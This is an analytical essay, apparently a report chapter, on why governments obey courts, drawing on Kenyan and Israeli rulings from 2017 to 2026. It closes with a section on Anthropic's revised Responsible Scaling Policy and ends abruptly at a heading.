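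Both outcomes are stable because each group comes out only if it expects the other to. When both stay at home, the government goes unpunished for its abuse, even though the groups' opinion of it is the same as when both come out. The cost of punishment in the earlier table therefore depends on what citizens expect of each other, and it can change overnight.

Weingast adds that real groups differ in what they want and what they suffer, which makes coordination even harder. A ruler can exploit this by abusing one group and sharing the proceeds with another. The favoured group then has no immediate reason to protest. It will help the abused group only if it believes that it could be next and that the abused group would help it in turn.

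Weingast's historical case is England's Glorious Revolution. In the early 1680s the Crown attacked one political party, the Whigs, with the support of the other, the Tories. James II then threatened the Tories too, and the parties combined against him in 1688. The settlement that followed listed things that no king might do. The parties still disagreed about a great deal, but they now agreed on which acts by the Crown they would both oppose. Weingast argues that limits on a ruler last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that it is in the ruler's own interest to respect them.

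Weingast's model is about constitutional limits in general. A court becomes useful when people accept that a limit exists but disagree about whether the government has crossed it. If each group in the example thought the other had a 20 per cent chance of joining a protest, it would lose 3.4 on average by protesting, and neither would protest. If a ruling against the government raised that estimate to 50 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 2.5 and both would protest. This works if everyone has heard the ruling and knows that everyone else has, whether or not they admire the judges.

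Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the idea to legal order without any central enforcer. In their account, ordinary people punish an offender by withdrawing cooperation or damaging his reputation. To do so, they need a common standard of what deserves punishment and an institution that can say what the standard requires. Hadfield and Weingast argue that this works only if the institution has certain qualities, among them stability, openness, universality and clarity, because people can't coordinate around decisions that are secret or hard to interpret.

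By this measure the Kenyan rulings on the BBI bill were good signals, because three courts in succession declared the bill unconstitutional, by 5–0, 7–0 and 5–2. The Israeli ruling on the reasonableness amendment was a poorer signal, because the justices split eight to seven and the government disputed their authority. An Israeli who supported the coalition could conclude that the judges, rather than the government, had crossed a limit. If half the population reads a ruling that way, people may turn out to protest on both sides instead of one.

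Israelis had also shown that they could coordinate without a court ruling. The 2023 protests took place every Saturday, so anyone who wanted to join knew when to come and could expect others to be there. A court is one of several possible sources of such shared expectations.

### Governments that want each other bound

In 2009 Clifford Carrubba, another political scientist, published a model of how courts develop in federal and international systems. These courts have even less power to enforce their rulings than national courts do, and the losing party may be a state with its own army. Carrubba and Gabel describe the basic situation in *Courts, Compliance, and the Quest for Legitimacy in International Law*. Governments sign an agreement to solve a collective action problem, in which all of them gain if everyone keeps the rules but each is tempted to cheat. The court can rule against a government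 that cheats, but it cannot enforce the ruling.

Suppose, for example, that several countries agree to open their markets, and a court finds that one of them has kept an unlawful tariff worth 10 units to its government. Access to the other markets is worth 3 units a year to that government. It will keep the tariff if the other governments would respond to defiance by closing their markets for two years, because it would lose only 6 units, but it will remove it if they would close them for five years, because it would lose 15.

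The other governments could retaliate without a court, but they would often disagree about whether a measure broke the trade agreement, and a country that retaliates against a lawful measure is itself in breach. The court's ruling settles which government is at fault, so the others can punish it without starting a general trade war. They have a reason to punish it because each wants the agreement to survive and expects to be the injured party in some later case.

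The same reasoning limits what the court can achieve. Each government knows that it may one day face a ruling that would be too damaging to obey, perhaps during a recession, and it may want the others to be lenient then. Governments may therefore tolerate disobedience to an unusually damaging ruling while still punishing disobedience to ordinary ones. A court of this kind can make governments give up moderately valuable advantages, but rarely something they regard as vital.

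A national government has no equals to retaliate against it, but political parties can restrain each other in a similar way if they take turns in office. A party that accepts limits while it governs can hope that its rivals will accept them later. Raila Odinga had reason to value such limits. He benefited when Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the presidential election of August 2017, was on the losing side when it stopped the BBI bill in the spring of 2022, and went back to it after the election that August. If he had helped to destroy the court's authority in the spring, he would have had nowhere to take his election petition.

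This motive is weak in a party that expects to stay in power indefinitely, and in a leader about to retire. It is also weak if each side suspects that the other will ignore the courts, since neither then expects anything in return for its own restraint. The model is therefore better at explaining how an established habit of obedience lasts than how rivals who distrust each other could start one.

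### Diffuse support

Vanberg's account depends on the public being willing to defend a court even after a ruling that many people dislike. Political scientists call this backing for the court as an institution diffuse support, as opposed to specific support, which is approval of particular decisions. A court with only specific support can't count on the public to defend it when a ruling disappoints a majority.

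The usual view is that diffuse support comes from principles. People who value democracy and the rule of law, and who think judges decide fairly, want courts to be powerful and will accept some defeats in return. Much of the evidence comes from older democracies. *Can Democratic Principles Protect High Courts from Partisan Backlash* (Bartels, Horowitz and Kramon, 2021) cites an influential claim by three American scholars that even *Bush v. Gore*, the ruling that decided the US presidential election of 2000, had little if any effect on loyalty to the US Supreme Court.

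Bartels and colleagues distinguish two reasons a person may want a court to be powerful. She may think it has a right to decide, or it may have recently been deciding in her favour. A single survey cannot tell these apart because she would give the same answer in both cases, so researchers have to ask the same people again after the court has ruled the other way.

### Kenya's Supreme Court in 2017

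Kenya provided an unusually good opportunity to do this, because its Supreme Court ruled for Odinga's side and then for President Uhuru Kenyatta's within three months, so supporters of both men saw their side win once and lose once. On 1 September 2017 the court annulled Kenyatta's election victory by four votes to two, the first time an African court had overturned a sitting president's win. In November it unanimously upheld his victory in the boycotted repeat election, in which he took 98 per cent of the vote.

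Bartels and colleagues interviewed 2,468 people across the country between 17 and 24 October, after the annulment and just before the repeat vote. They re-interviewed 1,297 of them in June and July 2018 and used 1,127 in the analysis after data quality checks. The researchers measured general support for the court's power with six questions, including whether the president should have to follow rulings he disagrees with and whether it might be better to do away with the court if it kept making controversial decisions. They combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 1. Two further questions measured support for the court's power over elections.

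In October 2017, Odinga's supporters scored 0.12 higher than Kenyatta's on the general scale, or about 0.65 standard deviations. That is a substantial gap for an attitude that is not supposed to depend on party. The gap was wider on power over elections, and widest on agreement with the annulment itself. We would expect this order if respondents distinguished, at least partly, between the court and its decision.

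After the November ruling, Odinga's supporters lowered their scores considerably and Kenyatta's raised theirs a little. With controls for age, sex, wealth and similar factors, the change among Odinga's supporters was 0.09 lower than among Kenyatta's on the general scale, and 0.19 lower on power over elections. A shift of 0.09 is real but modest, about what results if a person moves one step, say from "agree" to "neither", on two of the six questions.

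Odinga supporters who placed more value on the rule of law punished the court more, although the researchers, following the standard view, had expected them to punish it less. The partisan difference in the change was about 0.03 among people with the lowest score on support for the rule of law and about 0.13 among those with the highest. Support for democracy made no measurable difference, and neither education nor political knowledge reduced the reaction.

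This finding can be read less cynically. An Odinga supporter who cared deeply about lawful elections might have believed that the repeat vote was unlawful and that the court had failed in its duty, and so marked the court down because of her principles. Bartels and colleagues mention this possibility, but they also suggest that people with strong principles tend to be better informed and more engaged in politics, and that such people care more about who wins and are better at finding reasons why an unwelcome ruling was wrong. The survey can't separate these explanations, but the effect on the court is the same in either case.

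Perceptions of fairness were even less stable. Odinga's supporters thought the court markedly less fair after it ruled against them, and Kenyatta's thought it fairer. People seem to have judged the procedure partly by the result, although those who advise courts often assume that fair procedure earns the loyalty of losers. In an experiment, the researchers also prompted some respondents to think about fair procedure, and the prompt did not reduce the partisan reaction. But their checks suggested that the prompt had not changed what respondents thought about fairness, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

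The researchers also did not interview the same people before the annulment, so they cannot be sure that the gap of October 2017 was new. They note that in earlier surveys opposition voters had usually trusted the courts slightly less than the president's voters did, so the ruling probably reversed the pattern. Answers to the six questions were also not very consistent with one another. A standard measure of consistency, for which researchers usually want at least 0.70, was 0.58 in the first round and 0.45 in the second.

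The timing of the second interviews is also a problem. They took place seven or eight months after the ruling, after Kenyatta and Odinga had publicly reconciled in March 2018. About 80 per cent of respondents could recall no news of any other ruling in that period, but the reconciliation may have changed how both camps felt about the country's institutions. If it calmed Odinga's supporters, their immediate reaction was stronger than the survey recorded.

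### Attitudes in many countries

Almost everywhere, most people say they support courts when asked about them in general terms. The Afrobarometer survey interviewed 53,935 people in 34 African countries between 2014 and 2016. Bartels and colleagues report that 68 per cent of them wanted the president always to follow laws and court rulings, even those he considers mistaken, and 72 per cent agreed that courts are entitled to make decisions that bind the people. In a YouGov poll in the United States in February 2020, 76 per cent agreed with a similar statement about the president, but only 53.5 per cent agreed with the one about the people.

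These attitudes are not enough to restrain governments. If they were, African presidents would be about as obedient as American ones and courts across the continent would have become powerful long ago, but many of those courts have only recently begun to assert their independence. Opinions about democracy in general are no better as a guide. In surveys from 2010 to 2014, 97 per cent of Zimbabweans and 82 per cent of Rwandans said that a democratic system was a good way to govern a country, compared with 80 per cent of Americans. Agreeing with a principle in a survey does not require the considerable sacrifice of voting against one's own party for breaking it.

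Answers to more specific questions are less reassuring. In the Kenyan survey, 46 per cent of respondents thought that in some cases the government should be able to ignore the law to solve important social or economic problems, and 28 per cent thought it unnecessary to obey the laws of a government they had not voted for.

*Does Public Support for Judicial Power Depend on Who is in Political Power?* (Bartels and Kramon 2019) examines how partisanship affects support for judicial power across Africa. According to a summary by PoliSciData, people who support the president's party are less willing than others to give courts power over the president, but more willing to give them power over the people. This is a difficulty for Vanberg's account, because the voters a president most needs are the least inclined to defend a court against him.

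The survey evidence fits the idea that powerful people want courts to bind others. A president needs courts to make citizens pay taxes and accept convictions, and his supporters seem to value a strong judiciary partly for this reason. If he openly ignores a ruling, he gives his opponents an excuse to ignore the next one that favours him. But surveys of their voters cannot show whether presidents actually reason this way.

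Obedience is harder to measure across countries than attitudes to it. Suppose two governments each break the constitution 100 times, and each would obey 60 rulings and ignore 40. A cautious court that can predict which rulings its government will obey issues only those 60, and its country records perfect compliance. A bold court issues all 100, and its country records 60 per cent. Each court has restrained its government 60 times. A high rate of compliance can therefore mean that a court is strong or that it is timid.

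A cruder measure is whether the constitution survives. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, cite an estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 lasted no more than sixteen years. Kenya's, adopted in 2010, has just reached that age. Constitutions end for many reasons besides disobedience to judges, including wars and peaceful replacement. Still, the figure suggests that the self-enforcing limits Weingast described are hard to establish, and that countries where governments routinely obey courts are a poor guide to how that obedience begins.

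### When support follows party

These findings raise a serious objection to any theory that the public makes governments obey courts. A court most needs defenders when it blocks something the government badly wants. The government's own voters usually want it too, or can soon persuade themselves that the judges were biased. Opposition voters will support the court, but they did not vote for the government anyway, so it loses none of their votes by defying the ruling.

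In the subsidy example, the 40,000 voters who might desert the government must be people who would otherwise have voted for it. If party loyalty leads four in five of them to excuse its defiance, only 8,000 might still desert it, and the government then defies the ruling even if everybody notices. Greater transparency won't help, because the other 32,000 know what the government did and don't mind.

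Bartels and colleagues reply that support among the losers fell but did not disappear. Odinga's supporters still scored above 0.60 on the general scale after the November ruling. Kenyatta's supporters scored 0.53 in October, shortly after the court annulled their candidate's presidential victory. The researchers call these levels moderate and take them as a sign that courts can survive a confrontation. But 0.5 is the midpoint of the scale, so the average Kenyatta supporter was close to neutral about the court's power when the court most needed his side to accept it. The researchers concede that moderate support for the court also means moderate support for curbing it.

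They also observe that when a court loses support in one camp, it partly makes up the loss in the other. A court that rules for each camp from time to time can keep its overall support steady, whereas repeated rulings against the same camp could wear away that camp's support. This gives judges some reassurance and is one reason they may prefer narrow rulings. It is less reassuring where one party governs most of the time, since an honest court will rule against that party far more often than against anyone else. Overall support also isn't what restrains a government at the ballot box, because the government loses no votes when the court becomes more popular among people who already vote for the opposition.

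A government that ignores a court may face resistance in the streets. Opposition supporters have no votes to withdraw from the government, but they can march, strike and refuse to cooperate, which is the kind of punishment Weingast had in mind. For this purpose, a court needs a large, determined minority more than it needs a lukewarm majority. The Israeli protesters of 2023 mostly already opposed the coalition, yet Netanyahu suspended the judicial plan that March.

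Party loyalty also matters less when only a few people have to be convinced and they have professional reasons to follow the law. A police commissioner who expects to answer for his conduct under a later government will consider how the courts are likely to judge it then. In the 2026 broadcasting dispute, the council members who approved the sale of Channel 13 relied on a court order despite the cabinet's threats, and the buyers went ahead. They could all act without waiting for a majority of voters to agree with the judges. This seems the best answer to the objection, although it holds only while a government cannot replace such people with loyalists.

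Elections provide limited evidence of whether voters punish a government for defying the courts. Netanyahu's bloc lost its majority in October 2026, less than four months after his cabinet voted not to recognise the broadcasting council's decisions. Some voters may have been punishing the cabinet for that vote, but the electorate was also judging the government on war, conscription and the cost of living. The result does not show how many people would have changed sides over the courts alone.

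Governments sometimes obey for the simpler reason that they have little to gain by refusing, as Kenyatta's behaviour in 2017 suggests. After the Supreme Court annulled his election, his allies attacked it, and there were protests and death threats against it. His voters were close to neutral about its power. He nevertheless took part in the repeat election that the court had ordered. He had won the first count and had good reason to expect to win again, so he stood to gain little by refusing, and even a weak threat of punishment would have been enough to deter him. If he had expected to lose the second vote, he would have had much more reason to defy the court, and his voters might not have stopped him.

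## How courts limit their rulings and how governments retaliate

Judges have little influence over how angry voters will be if a government ignores a ruling, but they decide how much the ruling requires. A government gains less by ignoring a ruling that requires little of it. Judges can decide a case on narrow grounds, delay the decision's effect, or declare what the law is without ordering anyone to act. These are forms of restraint, meaning that the court does less than it believes it lawfully could.

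Retaliation is action against a court because of its decisions. A government may block the appointment of judges, cut the court's budget or jurisdiction (the range of cases it may hear), or refuse to recognise its office-holders. It can do all this while obeying every ruling. Retaliation is hard to distinguish from legitimate reform, since legislatures are entitled to decide how a country chooses its judges and which cases its courts hear. It helps to know whether politicians planned a measure before the ruling that supposedly provoked it.

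### A postponed amendment in Israel

On 3 January 2024, two days after it voided the reasonableness amendment, Israel's Supreme Court ruled on another amendment to a Basic Law, which the Knesset had passed in March 2023 to make it harder to remove a prime minister for incapacity. Until then the law had listed no grounds or procedure for declaring a prime minister incapacitated. Under the amendment, the prime minister could make the declaration himself. Otherwise the cabinet and the Knesset both had to make it, each by more than a simple majority and only for medical reasons.

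Netanyahu was on trial at the time and had agreed to limits on his conduct in office to avoid a conflict of interest. Cohen and Shany explain that the coalition wanted to prevent the attorney general from declaring him incapacitated for repeatedly breaking that agreement. She said she did not intend to do so.

The court held, by six votes to five, that the Knesset had abused its power to make Basic Laws by using it to solve one man's legal problem. The court had recognised this kind of abuse before, but had never found that an amendment written in general terms served a personal aim. Rather than void the amendment, the majority interpreted it as applying only from the next Knesset.

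The five dissenters accepted that the motive might have been personal, but they did not think anyone had shown that helping Netanyahu was the amendment's main purpose. Some also thought that if the Knesset had abused its power, the amendment should be treated as an ordinary law. This different form of restraint would have let the rule apply immediately, while allowing courts to test it against the Basic Laws like any other statute.

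Postponing the rule addressed the fault that the majority had found. A coalition that writes a rule for its own prime minister knows whom it is protecting. If the rule takes effect only after an election, it may protect a rival instead, so the coalition has to consider whether it would accept the rule in opposition. The delay removed most of the personal benefit without requiring the judges to call the rule itself unacceptable.

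Postponing the amendment instead of voiding it mainly benefited future prime ministers. For the rest of that Knesset's term, the postponement had the same effect on Netanyahu as voiding the amendment would have had. Cohen and Shany concluded that he was again legally exposed to a declaration of incapacity, and petitioners in another case were already asking the court to order one.

The ruling also had a drawback, because it let the amendment apply from the Knesset that Israelis elected on 27 October 2026. The amendment makes any prime minister very difficult to remove for non-medical reasons. Unless the Knesset changes it, a later prime minister who breaks a conflict-of-interest agreement will have the protection that the coalition tried to give Netanyahu and the court denied him.

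### The date of Kenya's next election

A Kenyan judge went further in August 2026 and postponed the entire effect of her ruling. Kenya's constitution requires a presidential election on the second Tuesday in August "in every fifth year". The electoral commission, the IEBC, was preparing to hold the next one on 10 August 2027. On 7 August, Justice M. Thande of the High Court at Malindi held that the correct date was 11 August 2026, four days later.

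According to allAfrica's *High Court Declares 2027 Election Date Unconstitutional* (2026), her reasoning depends on how one counts years. The previous election took place on 9 August 2022, so the fifth year after it runs from 9 August 2026 to 8 August 2027. The only second Tuesday in August within that period is 11 August 2026. The commission's date is two days after the period ends.

Thande rejected the argument that this would deprive President William Ruto of a guaranteed five-year term. In her view, the constitution does not guarantee five years, because a president serves until the next elected president takes the oath. She added that Kenya's drafters had fixed the date to stop presidents from choosing one that suited them, as they did under the old constitution.

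The judge declared the commission's plan unconstitutional but refused to order an election. The three petitioners had filed their case late, and parties, candidates and voters had prepared for 2027. She wrote that an order to vote within days would be "logistically impossible to implement" and would plunge the country into chaos. According to Pulse Kenya's *High Court rules 2027 presidential election date violates constitution* (2026), she suspended the declaration of invalidity until after the next general election.

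The judge seems to have had no sensible alternative. The commission could not have organised a national election in four days, so an order to hold one would have forced it to disobey. Officials who have to disobey one order may disobey the next more readily. Because the ruling required nothing of anyone, the government also had no immediate reason to attack the judge.

The people who won the case gained very little. If Thande was right, Kenyans had a constitutional right to choose a president in 2026 and will have to wait a year to do so. In the BBI case, the High Court used interim orders to stop the government from changing the legal position before judgment. The Malindi suspension, by contrast, protected the commission's existing plan after the judge had found it unlawful.

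The declaration could still affect the election after the one in August 2027. The judge's method would put that election on 12 August 2031, a year earlier than the commission's method would. A higher court might reject her reading because it would have Kenya voting about every four years, an odd result for the words "every fifth year". Her method would also make the election of 9 August 2022 unlawful, because it took place two days after the end of the fifth year following the vote of 8 August 2017. The suspension gives appeal judges time to consider these problems before anyone relies on the ruling.

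### Hayut's condition

Esther Hayut suggested conditional restraint, with the court reconsidering its power over Basic Laws if the Knesset made them much harder to change. Cohen and Shany think she probably had in mind a compromise proposed by Isaac Herzog, Israel's president, which combined a strict procedure for amending Basic Laws with immunity from judicial review for any law passed under it. Other justices in the two January cases also called for a Basic Law requiring a special majority for such changes.

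If amending the constitution had required 80 of the Knesset's 120 votes, the coalition that passed the reasonableness amendment with 64 would have needed 16 more from the opposition. It would have lost the power to amend the constitution alone. In exchange, its rivals would have lost that power too, and judges could no longer have voided changes that both sides agreed on.

This bargain looks reasonable, but the party that has to accept it has the least immediate need for it. A governing coalition gives up easy amendment at once and benefits only when it is in opposition. The bargain should appeal most to a coalition that expects to lose the next election, but such a coalition may have too little time left to negotiate it.

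A strict amendment procedure would also protect whatever rules were in force when it began, so each side would like to be the last to amend the constitution by a simple majority. A new majority would therefore want to undo its predecessor's changes before raising the threshold, and the defeated side would have good reason to call this a trick.

Hayut could not promise anything either. She had already retired from the court when the judgment appeared, and she said only that the court should think again. If the Knesset gave up its power to amend Basic Laws easily, later judges might still claim the power to void them. The Knesset could reduce this risk by writing the immunity into the new law, as Herzog proposed, but judges would have to accept that the Knesset could limit the court's jurisdiction this way.

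The suggestion did not weaken the court in January 2024, because nothing would change until the Knesset acted. If the Knesset did act, the court could lose a good deal of power. A two-thirds majority can also mistreat people, especially a minority with too few seats to block it, and the judges might then be unable to intervene. Hayut's reasoning rested on how easily one coalition could rewrite the rules, so it gives less protection against a change that most parties want.

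### The narrower Kenyan ruling

Kenya's Supreme Court may also have shown restraint in March 2022, when it stopped the BBI bill but rejected the basic structure doctrine. Kenyatta's bill failed either way, but the ruling left future governments much freer to amend the constitution than the lower courts' rulings would have.

The justices may have thought that the lower courts were wrong about the law. They gave detailed legal reasons, and their reading of the amendment rules was at least as plausible as the High Court's. Fear of Kenyatta doesn't convincingly explain the ruling, since he was about to leave office. If the justices were being cautious, they were probably thinking of later presidents and parliaments, who would have resented a limit that no referendum could remove.

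From the outside, a court that holds back looks the same as one that partly agrees with the government. The Malindi judgment is a clearer example of restraint because the judge said she was exercising it. The Israeli incapacity case is another, because the majority found a serious fault and then chose a mild remedy. The Kenyan Supreme Court found fewer faults, so it may not have been holding back at all.

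Whatever its motive, the court gave up a doctrine and also ended civil cases against a sitting president over his official acts. It based the result on a rule that a president can try to get around by working through allies. Parliament could have strengthened that rule by writing it into a statute, and had an opportunity to do so in 2026.

### Appointments and recognition

A court can void an amendment on its own, but it needs politicians to fill its vacancies. A government that has lost a case can therefore retaliate by not appointing judges. Governments also use inaction to avoid carrying out difficult orders.

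A minister who leaves seats empty can change how a closely divided court rules without changing its formal powers. Without the two retired justices, Hayut and Anat Baron, the Israeli court would have upheld the reasonableness amendment, although ten of the other 13 justices agreed that the court may review Basic Laws.

In Kenya, President Kenyatta refused to appoint judges who had sat on the BBI case. His refusal can't have begun as punishment for their ruling, because one of the petitioners had complained in court about the dispute over appointments two months before the judgment. The ruling may still have given him another reason to persist. The decision passed to Ruto when he took office on 13 September 2022.

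The petitioner's complaint also shows that the BBI judges knew about the risk before they ruled. They still ruled unanimously against the president on every main question. If Kenyatta meant his refusal as a warning to the judiciary, it did not make these judges more cautious.

Yariv Levin, the Israeli justice minister, used a different method when he refused to recognise Isaac Amit as the court's president. Amit could still hear cases, but the refusal gave ministers a standing excuse to reject anything that depended on his authority, and Levin did not have to break any particular order. A court has no obvious way to respond, because a minister's opinion about who leads it has no legal effect for the court to void.

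In 2025, the coalition also changed how Israel selects its judges. The change is hard to call retaliation for the rulings of January 2024, because Levin had announced his plan for the courts a year before them, and two weeks before the court ruled against Aryeh Deri's appointment. He evidently objected to the court's power in general rather than to any single judgment.

There is a serious argument for giving elected politicians more influence over the choice of judges. Justice David Mintz, dissenting in the reasonableness case, thought it undemocratic for the court to have the last word in the legal system. If judges have the last word, even over Basic Laws, voters can reasonably ask who picks them. Cohen and Shany found it ironic that Levin's campaign had ended with a stronger court, but the court's added strength also strengthened the argument for political control over who sits on it.

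In January 2024, Cohen and Shany thought the two rulings had effectively ended Levin's plan, though they expected the wider dispute to return after the war. The dispute did return, but they were too confident that the plan was over. The court had blocked only the parts that came before it, and the coalition later pursued another part through legislation.

The coalition then lost its majority in the election of October 2026. Israel's constitutional rules are easy to amend, so the coalition's successors could reverse its changes about as easily as it had made them. This limits the damage any one government can do. But each new majority may also rewrite the rules for selecting judges in its own favour, and the public may come to see every judge as one camp's appointee.

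### Kenya's Referendum Bill

Kenya's clearest legislative response to the BBI rulings came four years later, in February 2026, when the Senate's committee on justice published a bill setting out how the country should hold referendums. The committee's chairperson, Hillary Sigei, wrote in the Senate of Kenya's *Report on Consideration of the Referendum Bill, 2026* (2026) that the High Court, the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court had each pointed out the lack of such a law. Aaron Cheruiyot, the Senate majority leader, told The Standard (2026) that the BBI and an earlier popular initiative, Punguza Mzigo, had failed because of this gap.

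Opposition supporters suspect that politicians might use the law for another purpose. Many of their leaders connect the bill with proposals to lengthen the president's term, and People Daily's *Is Referendum Bill 2026 Kenya's new path to reviving the BBI agenda* describes a debate over whether it prepares the way for another large package of amendments. A more specific objection appeared in August, when Africa Intelligence's *Referendum bill faces backlash over tightened access to legal review* (2026) reported that the bill would bar legal action against referendum proposals still in preparation.

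Such a ban would matter because Kenyan judges have twice stopped constitutional amendments at that stage. They did so first in the BBI case and again in September 2025, when Justice Lawrence Mugambi barred Parliament from sending Ruto an amendment that would have written three public funds into the constitution. The petitioners complained partly about the lack of a referendum (Njane, 2025, *Court stops Parliament from forwarding Constitution Amendment Bill for assent*). Mugambi's order was stricter than the BBI order, which only suspended the effect of the president's signature.

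The Senate of Kenya's *The Referendum Bill, 2026* (2026), as published in February, contains no express ban. Under clause 20, a petition challenging the conduct or result of a referendum must reach the High Court within 14 days of the result being declared. A petition for a ruling on "any matter relating to the referendum" must come within 14 days of the proclamation or of the event complained about, whichever is later.

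The critics may be worried about the second deadline. If a president secretly organises a popular initiative in January and the commission proclaims the referendum in October, the 14 days run from October, so nobody loses the right to sue by waiting. But a government lawyer could argue that any petition filed before October is premature because the period has not begun. On that reading, the BBI petitioners would have had no case under the bill, because Kenya never proclaimed a referendum. Parliament may also have been considering an amendment to the February text that goes further.

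Even an express ban might fail. The High Court held in the BBI case that people may sue over a threatened breach of the constitution. An ordinary statute cannot take away a right that the constitution gives. Judges could read the bill as adding a special procedure for referendums while leaving the general right to sue intact, but that would put them in the uncomfortable position of defending their own jurisdiction against Parliament.

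If challengers did have to wait, the timetable would be tight. The bill requires at least 45 days between the notice of a referendum and the vote. If the notice counts as the proclamation, a challenger could take 14 days to file and the High Court 30 days to decide, so the ruling could come only one day before the vote. An appeal could easily continue after it. The table compares the bill's limits with the time the BBI case took.

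| Stage | BBI case | Limit in the published bill |
|---|---|---|
| High Court | 94 days from the first interim order to judgment | 30 days from filing |
| Court of Appeal | 99 days from the High Court's judgment | 14 days to appeal, then 60 days to decide |
| Supreme Court | 223 days from the Court of Appeal's judgment | No provision for an appeal |

The Senate committee received several requests for an explicit way to bring disputes to court before a vote. Aldrin Vundi Kasyoka, a member of the public, wanted people to be able to challenge the wording of a referendum question. The Linda Mwananchi Diaspora League proposed a seven-day period for such challenges, with a decision within 14 days. The committee rejected both proposals. The Electoral Law and Governance Institute for Africa suggested a general procedure for disputes before a referendum, but the committee declined to add one because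 it considered regulations the better place for it.

The committee refused to create a new route to court but did not close an existing one, and its other decisions do not suggest a campaign against judges. It agreed that the electoral commission should check only signatures and procedure, leaving deeper constitutional questions to the courts. It accepted a proposal to allow appeals to the Supreme Court, and agreed to address the risk that a president might sign an amendment before the period for challenging the result had ended.

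The bill even gives courts a power that the commission opposed. Under clause 25, filing a petition after a referendum automatically suspends the result until the court decides and the time for an appeal has passed. The commission wanted challengers to ask a judge for a suspension, as they must in election cases. PLO Lumumba, a law professor, warned that anyone could block a national vote with a frivolous petition, but the committee kept the automatic suspension.

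The bill would thus make courts powerful after a referendum, when they are politically weakest. A judge who voids a referendum overrules millions of people who have just voted, while one who stops a proposal early disappoints its promoters. Clause 34 would also require a fresh vote within 60 days after a referendum is voided. If the bill pushed challenges into this period, judges would have good legal tools but might be afraid to use them.

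The committee also turned down a proposal from the County Assemblies Forum to ban state officers, including the president, from starting, sponsoring or funding a popular initiative. A breach would have voided the whole process. The forum said the ban would put the Supreme Court's BBI ruling into law. The ruling still binds everyone without a statute, but the courts will have to work out case by case when a president is secretly behind a citizens' initiative. A 30-day hearing shortly before a vote gives them little of the time and evidence they would need to do that.

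On balance, the bill is better described as an adaptation to the rulings than as retaliation for them. It fills a gap that judges had complained about, and it would make a future initiative harder to stop on technical grounds. Politicians who lose a case over a defective procedure are entitled to write a better procedure. A ban on early challenges would be the strongest evidence of hostility, but the February text does not contain one.

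The bill had not become law by early October. Cheruiyot had told reporters that it was at its third reading and that the Senate would pass it within the week, but Mzalendo's tracking page, *The Referendum Bill* (2026), listed it at the earlier committee stage on 7 October.

### Whether restraint reduced retaliation

Comparing what happened after restrained rulings with what happened after bold ones could be badly misleading, because judges are more likely to hold back when they expect retaliation. Suppose a hostile government retaliates after 60 per cent of bold rulings and 40 per cent of restrained ones, while a friendly government retaliates after 10 per cent and 5 per cent. Restraint reduces retaliation under both governments. But if judges are bold only under the friendly government and restrained only under the hostile one, an observer will see retaliation after 10 per cent of bold rulings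 and 40 per cent of restrained ones, and will conclude that restraint provokes governments.

The Israeli cases don't show whether milder rulings reduce retaliation either. The court voided one amendment and postponed another in the same week, so we can't tell which ruling prompted a later measure. The coalition later changed judicial selection, and Levin refused to recognize Amit's position. The mild remedy of 3 January did not prevent these moves, though a harsher one might have brought a quicker or stronger response.

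Mild remedies would probably not have satisfied Levin anyway, because his original plan attacked the court's power to review legislation, and a court asserts that power even when it uses it gently. In 1995 the *Mizrahi* judges upheld the law before them but declared that they could void others, and politicians were still fighting that declaration nearly thirty years later. In the incapacity ruling, the court likewise only postponed one amendment, but it claimed the right to decide when any amendment takes effect. A government may be content with a postponement if it cares about a particular policy, but it has no reason to be if it objects to judicial review itself.

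Kenya offers slightly better evidence that restraint helps. The Supreme Court left politicians a lawful way to change the constitution, and they have since tried to use it, with the amendment on public funds and the bill on referendums. If the court had upheld the requirement for a constituent assembly, members of Parliament who wanted to change the constitution's core would have had a stronger reason to attack the judges. But Kenya also got a new president in September 2022, who had not sponsored the BBI and so had less reason to retaliate over its defeat.

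The Malindi ruling is too recent to show much about how the government will respond. It was restrained enough that the government did not need to respond before the 2027 election, and the attorney general can still appeal. The ruling would be seriously tested only if higher courts upheld the judge's count and a president elected in 2027 then had to face the voters a year earlier than planned.

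## What reviewers of AI developers can and cannot do today

Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude AI models, adopted a safety framework called the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The second version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), describes the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic replaced that commitment with a weaker one on 24 February 2026.

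The replacement, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Most of the safeguards that would keep catastrophic risk reliably low are now among the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### Why Anthropic dropped the pledge

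Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the new version. The first was that tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available before the trials ended.

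The second reason was political. Anthropic had hoped that governments would step in as models approached dangerous capabilities, but the US federal government had become more interested in competitiveness. The third was that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

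These reasons stem from a collective action problem like the one facing governments that sign a trade agreement. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused loses its influence. Unlike those governments, AI developers have no agreement and no court to rule on who broke it. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, and it gave up the pledge before ever having to pause under it.

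Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the company broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust each other. He gives the company credit for saying so in advance. Anthropic answers that it always meant the policy to change as it learned more. Both can be right, because a company may reserve the right to change a promise and still lose people's trust by doing so.

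Some of the pledge survives in the newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for the model's safety, but Anthropic has not yet matched their precautions. The company decides whether either situation exists and expects that it will often lack the information to tell. It says it may pause in other circumstances too.

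### Who could have stopped the change

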